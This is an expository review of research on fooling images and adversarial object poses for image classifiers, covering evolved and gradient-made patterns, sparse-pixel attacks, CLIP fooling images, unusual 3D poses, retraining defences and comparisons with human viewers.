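A mutated copy of the highest-scoring image for one class can become the highest-scoring image for another. In one run, the top images for three kinds of lizard looked much alike, and so did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A separate run produced different patterns for the same lizards, which suggests that there are many ways to fool a network for each class.

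### Storing the image as pixels or as a formula

The changes a mutation can make depend on how the program stores the image. Direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers. These numbers start out random. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in each mutant, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations, or batches of mutants. An ImageNet mutant therefore differs from its parent in about 20,000 numbers at the start, about 20 after 10,000 generations, and fewer than one on average after 15,000. Because each number changes independently of its neighbours, the images look like television static.

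The other encoding stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns its colour. The program draws the image by running the CPPN once for every pixel. Mutations alter the CPPN's weights, connections and functions, so they change pixels only indirectly.

CPPNs tend to produce regular patterns because they combine functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve centred on the image's vertical midline has the same value at equal distances to the left and right, so the two halves of the image mirror each other. A sine of the vertical position rises and falls at equal intervals, which gives bands that repeat from top to bottom. A single mutation can change the spacing of all the bands. The CPPNs also start with no hidden units and gain them over time, so the search produces simple patterns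 before complicated ones.

This encoding can produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder chose which CPPN images would have offspring, and bred pictures that they then named after objects. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name. The encoding alone therefore does not explain why evolution with a CPPN can end in an unrecognisable image.

### As confident as on real photographs

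On MNIST, both encodings produced images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence for all ten digits. The direct pixel encoding took fewer than 50 generations, and the CPPN encoding took only a few. None of the images looked like handwriting, although the CPPN images had traces of it. Those labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

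Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it was trained on only 60,000 images. Evolving pixels directly was indeed less effective against a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the thousand classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. Images evolved with CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many exceeded 99.99%.

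For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's confidence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical CPPN pattern scored as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph. A threshold of 88% would have rejected about half of the patterns, but also more than half of the correctly labelled photographs.

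The patterns contain features of the class they are labelled as. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so the rest of the object can be missing. Many images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, even though real photographs rarely repeat a feature such as a pair of fox ears many times. The researchers infer that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure.

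Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. ImageNet has many breeds of each, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Alternatively, the features that raise the score for Japanese spaniel may also raise the score for Blenheim spaniel, so that softmax divides the probability between them. In that case, confidence is lower because the classes are similar, and the network is no better at detecting that the image contains no dog.

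### Gradient ascent and plain noise

Someone who has the network's weights can make these patterns by following gradients instead of using evolution. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all ImageNet pictures, which is nearly blank, and added very faint noise. They followed the gradient of the chosen class's probability until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at each step made features of the class easier to see and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. When they also blurred the image more strongly, some images became even clearer, but confidence never reached 99% for many classes.

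Random noise can be enough to fool some classifiers of small images. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images, drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ran MNIST classifiers on them. They counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 50%. A maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A similar network for CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. On MNIST, a linear classifier made errors on 59.8% of the images, and a radial basis function network made none.

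These results required no search or gradient, but the noise was extreme. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as in the same paper's other MNIST experiments, about two-thirds of the noise values were outside the range of any real picture. The section after next explains why a network's confidence tends to grow with such large values.

An attacker using pure noise can rarely choose the label. Of the noise images that the maxout network mistook for digits, it labelled 45.3% as a 5 and none as an 8. The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its mistakes as frogs and none as airplanes, ships or trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues targeted a particular class by taking one step from the noise along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10, this always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, with an average of 75.3% across classes. The attacker can retry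 with fresh noise, so an airplane takes about four attempts. Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet, and attributed the elaborate shapes in its images to the encoding.

A gradient search can also start from a photograph and change it until it shows no object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by requiring the picture to change by at least a set distance while keeping its original label. Each step makes that label more likely, and if the image is still too close to the photograph, the program pushes it further away. CIFAR-10 pictures turned into coloured noise this way, and the network still gave them their original labels with a confidence of about 1.0.

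Five people then tried to name the objects. They recognised 88% of the pictures after small changes and 8% after the largest ones, where they mostly answered "cannot tell". The sample is very small, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. A standard calibration test would not detect the problem, because the label still matches the photograph the search started from and the network therefore counts as confident and correct. Borji measured a calibration error of about zero.

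### More queries, fewer pixels

Evolving pixels directly worked poorly on ImageNet, which could mean that networks trained on a million photographs resist noise. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) tested this in *SPOOF* by repeating both evolutionary attacks with the original settings and with far more attempts. Besides AlexNet, they attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. ViT-B/16 is a standard test model and not the strongest classifier available today, although they describe it as arguably the state of the art.

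They measured effort in queries, where one query is one image run through the network. MAP-Elites uses each query for all 1,000 classes at once, so they divided its total by 1,000. The original CPPN search made 400 mutants in each of 5,000 generations, or two million queries, which is 2,000 per class. The table gives the median confidence across the classes.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
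|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original length | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct pixels, original length | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

At the original search length, the AlexNet results closely match those of 2014. With about six times as many queries, the result for direct pixels on AlexNet rose from 25.9% to 99.9%, higher than the result for CPPNs. The network had appeared resistant to noise because the original search was too short. The shrinking mutation rate may also have contributed, because it would have left that search making almost no progress in its last few thousand generations.

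ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with noise, even at the original length. Linsley and colleagues found that vision transformers need larger adversarial changes than convolutional networks on average, so resistance to small changes in a photograph evidently doesn't carry over to images without an object. Three models are too few to tell whether the transformer design or this model's training is responsible.

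The last row of the table is a new attack, for which Gupta and colleagues dropped the population of champions altogether. SPOOF works on one image and one class at a time:

1. Start with a black image.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour values.
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the probability of the target class goes up, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
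5. Repeat from the second step until the queries run out.

The final images are almost entirely black:

| Model | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

On ResNet-50, 1.25% of the pixels is about 630 of 50,176. The gap between median and mean shows that a minority of classes on AlexNet and ResNet-50 stayed at low confidence, while almost all classes on ViT-B/16 reached high confidence. The share of classes fooled is a weaker measure than it sounds, because a class can evidently count as fooled at low confidence. By the same measure, the original direct-pixel search fooled AlexNet on 65% of classes, with a median confidence of only 26%.

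A search that never accepts a lower score can easily get stuck at a local maximum. SPOOF usually doesn't, so for most classes there must be a series of single-pixel changes that keeps raising the score from a black image until the classifier is nearly certain. Starting from a white image slowed the attack somewhat, and starting from random noise worked worst, especially on ResNet-50.

### How few pixels are enough

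Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, objected that earlier fooling images contain real fragments of the object, such as the stitching on a baseball, and that a network might be responding to those. They made sparse fooling images, which are a single colour except for a few pixels. In images of 32 by 32 pixels, changing five pixels was enough to obtain high confidence in some classes.

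For a linear classifier with two classes, they worked out exactly when such an image exists. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image starts out black. For each pixel, take the weight for the target class minus the weight for the other class. The attacker does best to turn the k pixels with the largest positive differences fully on. The confidence then reaches a level M if

sum of the k largest differences ≥ ln( M / (1 − M) )

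The right-hand side is 2.2 for a confidence of 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The linear classifier in the previous section had weights with an average size of 0.01. About 220 values with weights of that size would be enough to reach 90%, which is 0.15% of the 150,528 values in a colour picture. An attacker who picks the values with the largest weights needs fewer. Small weights add up as they do in an adversarial example, but here the attacker changes a few values by a large amount instead of changing all of them slightly.

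The sparse images look nothing like photographs, but after several layers a deep network's internal values for them resemble those for real pictures. Kumano and colleagues compared four small designs and found that the most vulnerable was one with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and discards its position within the patch. The network then counts a feature as present even if nothing connects it to the rest of an object. Max pooling can't be the whole explanation, since ViT-B/16 doesn't use it and was the easiest for SPOOF to fool. According to Gupta and colleagues, the earlier method failed to fool ImageNet classifiers, for which a few pixels seem not to be enough.

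### Does another network agree?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit accidents of one network's training by showing them to a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved against an ImageNet network, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. But both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the two networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident for 27.3%. When two ImageNet networks agreed on a label, the network the image was evolved against was almost always more confident.

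Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Near certainty thus transfers to other networks less often than the label does. A second network's low confidence could expose many of these images, provided the attacker hasn't included that network in the search.

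Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to fool AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (which is similar to AlexNet) together, scoring each image by its average confidence across the three networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median over all classes was 65.2%, lower than for AlexNet alone, so combining the networks made such images harder to find but not impossible.

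When images are altered until they look like noise, a second network is less likely to keep the original label if the images are more complex. Borji found that a second network kept the label for about 97% of MNIST images, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of images from ten ImageNet classes. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. The altered digits still contain patterns that other classifiers use, but the patterns left in the ImageNet photographs appear to influence only the network that guided the search.

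### Can people guess the label?

People who recognise nothing in a fooling image may still be able to guess the label a network would give it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the CPPN images and asked which of two labels a machine had given each one. One label was AlexNet's and the other was from a different image in the set. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another version, participants chose among all 48 labels, and 88% of them did better than chance.

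In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected to that last figure. Chance is one match in 48, so a participant with two matches counts the same as one with 48. By this count, a group guessing at random would score about 45%. The average participant agreed with AlexNet on about 10% of the images, or roughly five out of 48, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of the experiment agreed on half of the images. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance, while a few others, such as the one for "chainlink fence", looked like the object.

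The choice of alternative labels also greatly affected how often people agreed with AlexNet. AlexNet labels one image with a glowing orange curve a "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which suit a glowing curve. Over ten such images, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. AlexNet was more than 99% confident when choosing from all thousand labels.

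The two teams also got different results for images that look like static. Zhou and Firestone used eight images evolved by Nguyen and colleagues, and people matched them to their labels 29% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. On close inspection, these images often have a faint shape near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made their own images by starting from noise and following the gradient, and people agreed with the network only at chance level for every image. They also tried images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were tempting, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed more than 90% of the time.

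The measurements are compatible. Evolved patterns often contain colours and textures that narrow the label down to a group, so people beat chance, but people can rarely use them to single out one class. Images made with gradients can lack even these clues. Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. Someone can choose "volcano" as the best of four labels and still be sure that the picture doesn't show a volcano. A softmax classifier's output only measures how the classes compare with each other, so an image that resembles one class well and no other class nearly as well is labelled with near certainty.

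### One image for many captions

Models such as CLIP compare pictures with text, and a single image can match many captions at once in the model's scoring. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for images that match a whole list of captions better than real pictures do. Each step of the search increases the image's similarity to the caption that currently fits worst.

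Three methods produced these images. The first starts from random noise and follows the gradient. The second evolves the input to an image generator, using CLIP to score the resulting pictures, and needs no access to the weights. The third, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a real photograph and can change each pixel value by up to 15 of its 256 levels. The PGD results still look like photographs with some odd texture, and limits of 10 levels or less worked poorly.

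For ten famous paintings, the similarity between each picture and its own title was about 0.3, while the image made from noise reached about 0.54 with every title. In a larger test on 25 ImageNet classes, a single image made from noise had a higher similarity to the class names than 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. The image made with PGD outscored 99.76% of the photographs, and the evolved image outscored 97.92%. The three images also outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs from the other 975 classes, whose names were not used in the search.

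These scores are similarities, not softmax probabilities. If an image matches 25 captions equally well and the model has to choose among them, softmax gives each caption a probability of only 4%, which is very low confidence. The danger is in image search, where the model ranks pictures against a fixed caption, so one planted image could come first for many different searches.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap, a known property of such models. CLIP tends to place pictures and captions in separate regions of its internal space, so even a perfect photograph of a dog stays some distance from the words for it. Real pairs reach a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and this leaves room for unnatural images to score higher. When the researchers moved the two regions closer together, the image made from noise outscored only 3.2% of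 real photographs, down from 99.92%. A new image made to fool the adjusted model still outscored 63.2%. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general kind, were also vulnerable.

### Training a network to recognise fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend an MNIST network by retraining it with 6,000 CPPN fooling images in an eleventh class, but evolution found new images that fooled the retrained network. They added some of these to the class and trained again, going through 15 networks in this way. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the median confidence on newly evolved ones was still 99.15%.

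The same idea worked much better on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the network's median confidence in new CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a CPPN pattern is easier to tell from a photograph than from a digit. The network probably learned to recognise the style of CPPN images, since it put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the new class even though people had bred them to be recognisable.

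Gupta and colleagues repeated the defence on their three networks and had much less success. It clearly worked in only one of the nine combinations of network and attack. For the extended search with direct pixels on ResNet-50, median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, and the share of classes fooled fell from 96% to 35%. In the other eight combinations, the median stayed within nine percentage points of its old value, and in five it rose. For CPPN images on AlexNet, where the original defence had worked so well, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%.

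The difference probably comes from how much of the network they retrained. Nguyen and colleagues put AlexNet through a full training run of about ten days. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the network had to recognise the new class using features learned from photographs alone. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what thorough retraining could achieve. They also gave SPOOF 150,000 queries per class on the retrained networks, three times as many as before, and it ended above 97% on all three. They report that retraining delays SPOOF, but the length of the delay can't be worked out from the final figures. The 11.7% on AlexNet may also reflect a delay, because it comes from a search of the original length, and a longer search had already overcome AlexNet's apparent resistance to direct pixels.

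Other attempts have run into the same problem as on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on pure noise, but one gradient step from the noise still fooled it. Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP to match noise and evolved images to a special caption while the evolution kept adapting. The model then rejected the old images, but a new one made afterwards scored about as well as real photographs. They also trained a separate network that detected their PGD images with 99% accuracy, but they tested it only on images made by the same procedure, not against an attacker trying to evade it. Kumano and colleagues gave sparse fooling images a class of their own, and the network detected further examples with the same background colour but missed most of those with a different one.

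## Familiar objects rendered in unusual poses

An overturned school bus still has a correct label, unlike a pattern that depicts no object. Alcorn and colleagues found that a good ImageNet classifier mislabeled about 97% of randomly chosen poses of a typical object, so they hardly had to search for poses that caused errors.

The classifier made most of these errors with low confidence. Its median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, far below the near certainty that fooling images reach. But some errors had a confidence of 0.7 or more, and these occurred throughout the range of poses.

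### How the search works

The method needs a 3D model, a renderer and a classifier. The 3D model describes an object's surface as a mesh of triangles, about 10,000 on average here, together with an image called a texture that gives the surface its colours. The renderer is a graphics program that draws the model as a camera would see it. Alcorn and colleagues kept the shape, texture, background and camera fixed and changed only six numbers. Three of them are angles: yaw turns the object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it to one side. The other three shift the object sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. The search then goes as follows:

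1. Choose three angles and three shifts.
2. Rotate every corner of the mesh by the three angles, then add the shifts.
3. Render the picture and run the classifier on it.
4. Read off the probability of one chosen wrong class.
5. Change the six numbers in a way that should raise this probability, and return to the second step.

In symbols, the search looks for the w that maximises

fₜ(R(w))

where w stands for the six numbers, R(w) is the rendered picture and fₜ is the softmax probability of the target class t. An attacker who changes pixels has about 150,000 values to work with and can add traces of the target class directly. With six numbers, the attacker has to find a pose in which the object already happens to look like the target, at least to the network.

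### Three ways to choose the next pose

Alcorn and colleagues compared three versions of the last step, one of which was random search. The object's size in the picture strongly affects the label, so they first tried ten random poses at each of 30 distances, then drew more random poses from the range between the two best distances.

Another search follows gradients, which it estimates by comparing pairs of renders that differ slightly in one setting. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine so that 0° and 360° count as the same angle. This gives nine numbers in total, so each gradient takes 18 renders, two for each number. Ordinary graphics software is fast enough for this.

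The last version uses a differentiable renderer, which calculates the gradient by formula. An ordinary renderer doesn't give useful gradients because each pixel takes the colour of the surface behind it. If the object moves slightly, a pixel may keep its colour or, if an edge passes over it, jump to a different one. The differentiable renderer replaces these jumps with gradual transitions.

For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that came up most often in random poses. Each method made 50 attempts at each target, with 100 steps per attempt. The table gives medians.

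| Search | Attempts that reached the target label | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradients estimated from pairs of renders | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Gradients calculated by formula did worst. The formula describes an approximation of the drawing process, and Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. A pair of renders, by contrast, measures how the classifier's output actually changes when the object moves. Splitting each rotation into 50 successive ones improved the differentiable renderer's results, and the 32% includes this improvement. Viewing the object from six cameras at once didn't help.

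The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the differentiable renderer also produced lower-quality images under somewhat different lighting and camera settings. But in preliminary tests with that renderer alone, estimated gradients still worked better.

The 92% figure applies only to labels that random poses had already produced often, so it is weak evidence of how easily a pose can be found for an arbitrary label. Even with these easier targets and the best method, the typical probability of the target label was only 0.41.

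### What Inception-v3 got wrong

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, which had 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic: 20 vehicles and 10 other things a driver might meet, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a dog. They used a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet pictures so that the classifier couldn't use the surroundings to identify the object.

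To check whether the classifier failed because of the poses or because the pictures were artificial, the researchers rendered each object upright from 12 directions and at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these ordinary views correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.78.

They then rendered a million random poses of each of the 30 objects under each of three kinds of lighting (bright, medium and dark), or 90 million pictures altogether. The median accuracy over the objects was 3.09%. Accuracy was 0.29% for a jeep, 3.48% for the school bus, 26.32% for a street sign and 49.88% for an umbrella. The few easy objects raised the mean to about 7%. Accuracy was low in all three kinds of lighting.

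The wrong labels covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Those with confidence above 0.7 covered 797 classes, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels at this level. One render of a fire truck was labeled "fireboat" with 0.98 confidence. These confident errors were spread fairly evenly over all angles and distances, while the correct answers clustered around particular angles and at short distances.

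Someone looking for confident errors can find them by sampling poses at random, without using gradients. For each object, Inception-v3 mislabelled at least 1,350 poses out of three million with a confidence of 0.9 or more. But a user who encounters objects in whatever pose they happen to be in will mostly see errors with low confidence, typically 0.21.

### How small a turn is enough

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how easily changing a single setting makes a correct label wrong. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and gave one setting at a time 100 new random values, leaving the others unchanged. The table again gives medians.

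| Setting | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in the area the object takes up |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Rotations of 8 to 10 degrees were enough to change the label. But the starting points were random poses that the classifier labelled correctly, typically with a confidence of about 0.4, so many were probably close to a decision boundary. Such a small rotation is much less likely to change the label of an upright bus seen from the front. Inception-v3 labelled most upright objects correctly from all sides.

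### What the 97% figure covers

According to the paper's abstract, networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space. That share depends on which poses are included. The researchers drew all three rotation angles uniformly from a full circle, so a bus was as likely to be upside down as upright. They kept the object's centre inside the picture, but parts of an object close to the camera could extend past the edge.

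Many of the objects must also have been small in the picture. The random distances spanned 28 units, while the ordinary views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera. If both tests used the same scale, more than two-thirds of the random poses put the object farther away than any of the ordinary views did.

Many of the mislabelled renders are recognisable, but nobody checked each one, and Alcorn and colleagues say that assigning an arbitrary pose to a class is an ill-posed task. So no viewer could correctly label some of the pictures in the mislabelled 97%.

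Small size can't explain all the failures. When the researchers ran the same random search on three soccer balls, which look much the same from any angle, Inception-v3 misclassified only 4 to 5% of the pictures. The error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a table tennis ball, though the wrong labels were often sensible, such as "golf ball". A soccer ball's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise, but these results suggest that rotation causes much of the difficulty with other objects.

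Alcorn and colleagues also looked for such errors outside the simulation. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 mislabelled and rendered their own models in matching poses. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked unlike ImageNet pictures. Videos of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, filmed from strange angles, also produced confident errors. This is good evidence that adversarial poses exist in the real world, but it doesn't show how often a camera on a street would capture one.

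### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

For each object, the researchers showed 1,350 of Inception-v3's confident errors to two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. These rates are much weaker evidence of transfer than they would be for pixel changes, because Inception-v3 was already wrong on about 97% of random poses. AlexNet was wrong on 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 raised its error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

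When AlexNet misclassified an image, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7% of the time. Random guessing among a thousand classes would produce a match about 0.1% of the time, so the networks share some mistakes, though their wrong labels usually differed from Inception-v3's.

The researchers also tested YOLOv3, which locates and labels objects and was trained on a different set of photographs with only 80 classes. They used the 13 objects that fitted those classes and that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. It failed on 75.5% of the adversarial poses but on only about 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, so the two systems fail on many of the same poses. The failure rate varied widely between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in four of its 1,350 adversarial poses and the jeans in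 about 70% of theirs.

The shared difficulty may come partly from the training photographs, since people usually photograph buses from the front or the side and rarely from below. For each of a selection of adversarial poses, Alcorn and colleagues used AlexNet's internal values to find the closest matches among the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the object's class. None of these matches looked similar to the adversarial pose.

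### Retraining on adversarial poses

If the training photographs lack such poses, adding them might help. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 30 new classes, one for each object, with 1,300 adversarial poses in each. They tested it on a million new random poses of each object, and on seven other 3D models of the same kinds of object, such as a different school bus. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the original ImageNet label or the new class for that kind of object.

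| Median error rate | Original AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Known objects, confidence above 0.7 | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Held-out objects, confidence above 0.7 | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned to recognise the 30 models from almost any angle, but little of this carried over to other models. The researchers point out that it may have used the grey background to tell renders from photographs, and colours or other simple features to tell the 30 objects apart. They suspect that many more 3D models would help, but good ones were scarce and expensive.

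The percentages in the last two rows can be read in two ways. The test poses were random, not chosen for high confidence, and the description suggests that the percentages are shares of all these poses. If so, the original AlexNet gave a confident wrong label to 87.8% of the poses of a typical known object. It would then be very different from Inception-v3, whose median confidence on its errors was 0.21, and only some networks would have low confidence in their pose errors. The percentages could also be the share of confident answers that were wrong, in which case the two networks may have behaved more alike.

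The two sets of objects aren't equally hard. The original AlexNet hadn't trained on any of the 3D models, yet its rates were 87.8% on one set and 48.2% on the seven held-out objects. With so few held-out objects, the fall to 33.3% after retraining is weak evidence that retraining reduces false confidence on new objects.

### Larger networks and objects in plain view

Better classifiers soon followed Inception-v3 and AlexNet. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny tested 38 later, mostly larger networks on their own dataset, ObjectPose. It has 27,540 images of 17 objects, each rotated about one axis at a time and shown against two suitable backgrounds and a grey one. The objects stay at a fixed size, so none appear as tiny and distant as those that may have contributed to the 97%. The researchers included only objects that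 ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were within 10° of upright.

Under these conditions, turning the object lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points. The drop ranged from 14.5 points, for a network trained with 300 million images, to 45.5 points. The amount of training data mattered most, provided the network was large enough to benefit from it, while the type of network and the training objective made little difference. All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90° out of the image plane. Rotation within the plane was only slightly easier for most of them.

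Accuracy fell further when Abbas and Deny combined changes. Turning the objects about all three axes and also changing their size lowered it by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points compared with ordinary poses, though the best network was still right 75% of the time. For most networks, the chance of being right under both changes was close to the product of the chances under each. By this rule, a network that recognises 80% of rotated objects and 60% of resized ones would recognise 48% of objects that are both rotated and resized. Alcorn and colleagues varied rotation, distance and position together, so by this rule alone accuracy in their tests should be far lower than on ObjectPose.

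The networks did better on real photographs than on rendered images. Abbas and Deny tested them on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around ordinary objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on photographs taken from usual angles, though four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. But someone walking around a chair rarely films it from below, so the videos probably leave out many of the hardest views.

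### People and networks under time limits

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that even the best network made errors that people wouldn't make. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, and asked people and networks to choose between the correct label for each picture and a wrong one that a strong network, EfficientNet, had ranked highly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

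Twenty-four people first saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of coloured noise to interrupt visual processing. Later they saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
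| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Given enough time, people recognized rotated objects as well as upright ones, but when they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to gather more evidence or to pass signals back to earlier stages of vision. The networks they tested process every picture in a single pass, so they can't spend longer on a hard one.

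The choice of pictures put the five networks, which did not include EfficientNet, at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had mislabelled nearly half of the rotated pictures, and other networks tend to share its mistakes. On the rest, which EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the gap between the networks and people was smaller but still large. The five networks averaged 80.0% on these pictures, while people were almost always right.

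People and networks can score similarly at 40 milliseconds without seeing in the same way. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures, so Ollikka and colleagues measured how far agreement exceeded chance. Networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but their mistakes overlapped much less with people's.

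All the networks classified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people could tell from its overall shape that it wasn't one. People who only glimpsed a jellyfish often chose "lampshade", but the networks classified it correctly. The researchers infer from examples like these that people rely more on an object's structure and networks more on its details. Nguyen and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about networks from their work on evolved patterns.

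Models that handle both images and text varied widely on the same test. On rotated objects, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people without a time limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, slightly below the average of the plain classifiers. All three date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. These models receive the two labels with the picture, so they may be able to check each label against it, as people can. Ollikka and colleagues also mention training data as a possible reason for Gemini's lead.

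### Searching for bad viewpoints of real objects

The pose search requires a 3D model, which most real objects don't have. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) built one from about 100 photographs of the object by training a neural radiance field, a small network that returns the colour and density at any point in space as seen from any direction. Adding these up along each line of sight produces a picture from a new viewpoint.

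A photographer can't place a camera in exactly the right spot, and the generated picture differs slightly from the real object. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p over camera positions to maximise

average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ · entropy of p

The first term favours viewpoints that the classifier gets wrong. The second term, entropy, measures how spread out the distribution is and keeps the search from narrowing to a single point. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Exact gradients through the renderer would have required more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400-by-400-pixel picture. Like Alcorn and colleagues, Dong and colleagues estimated the gradients from the classifier's outputs, using 50 sample viewpoints at each step.

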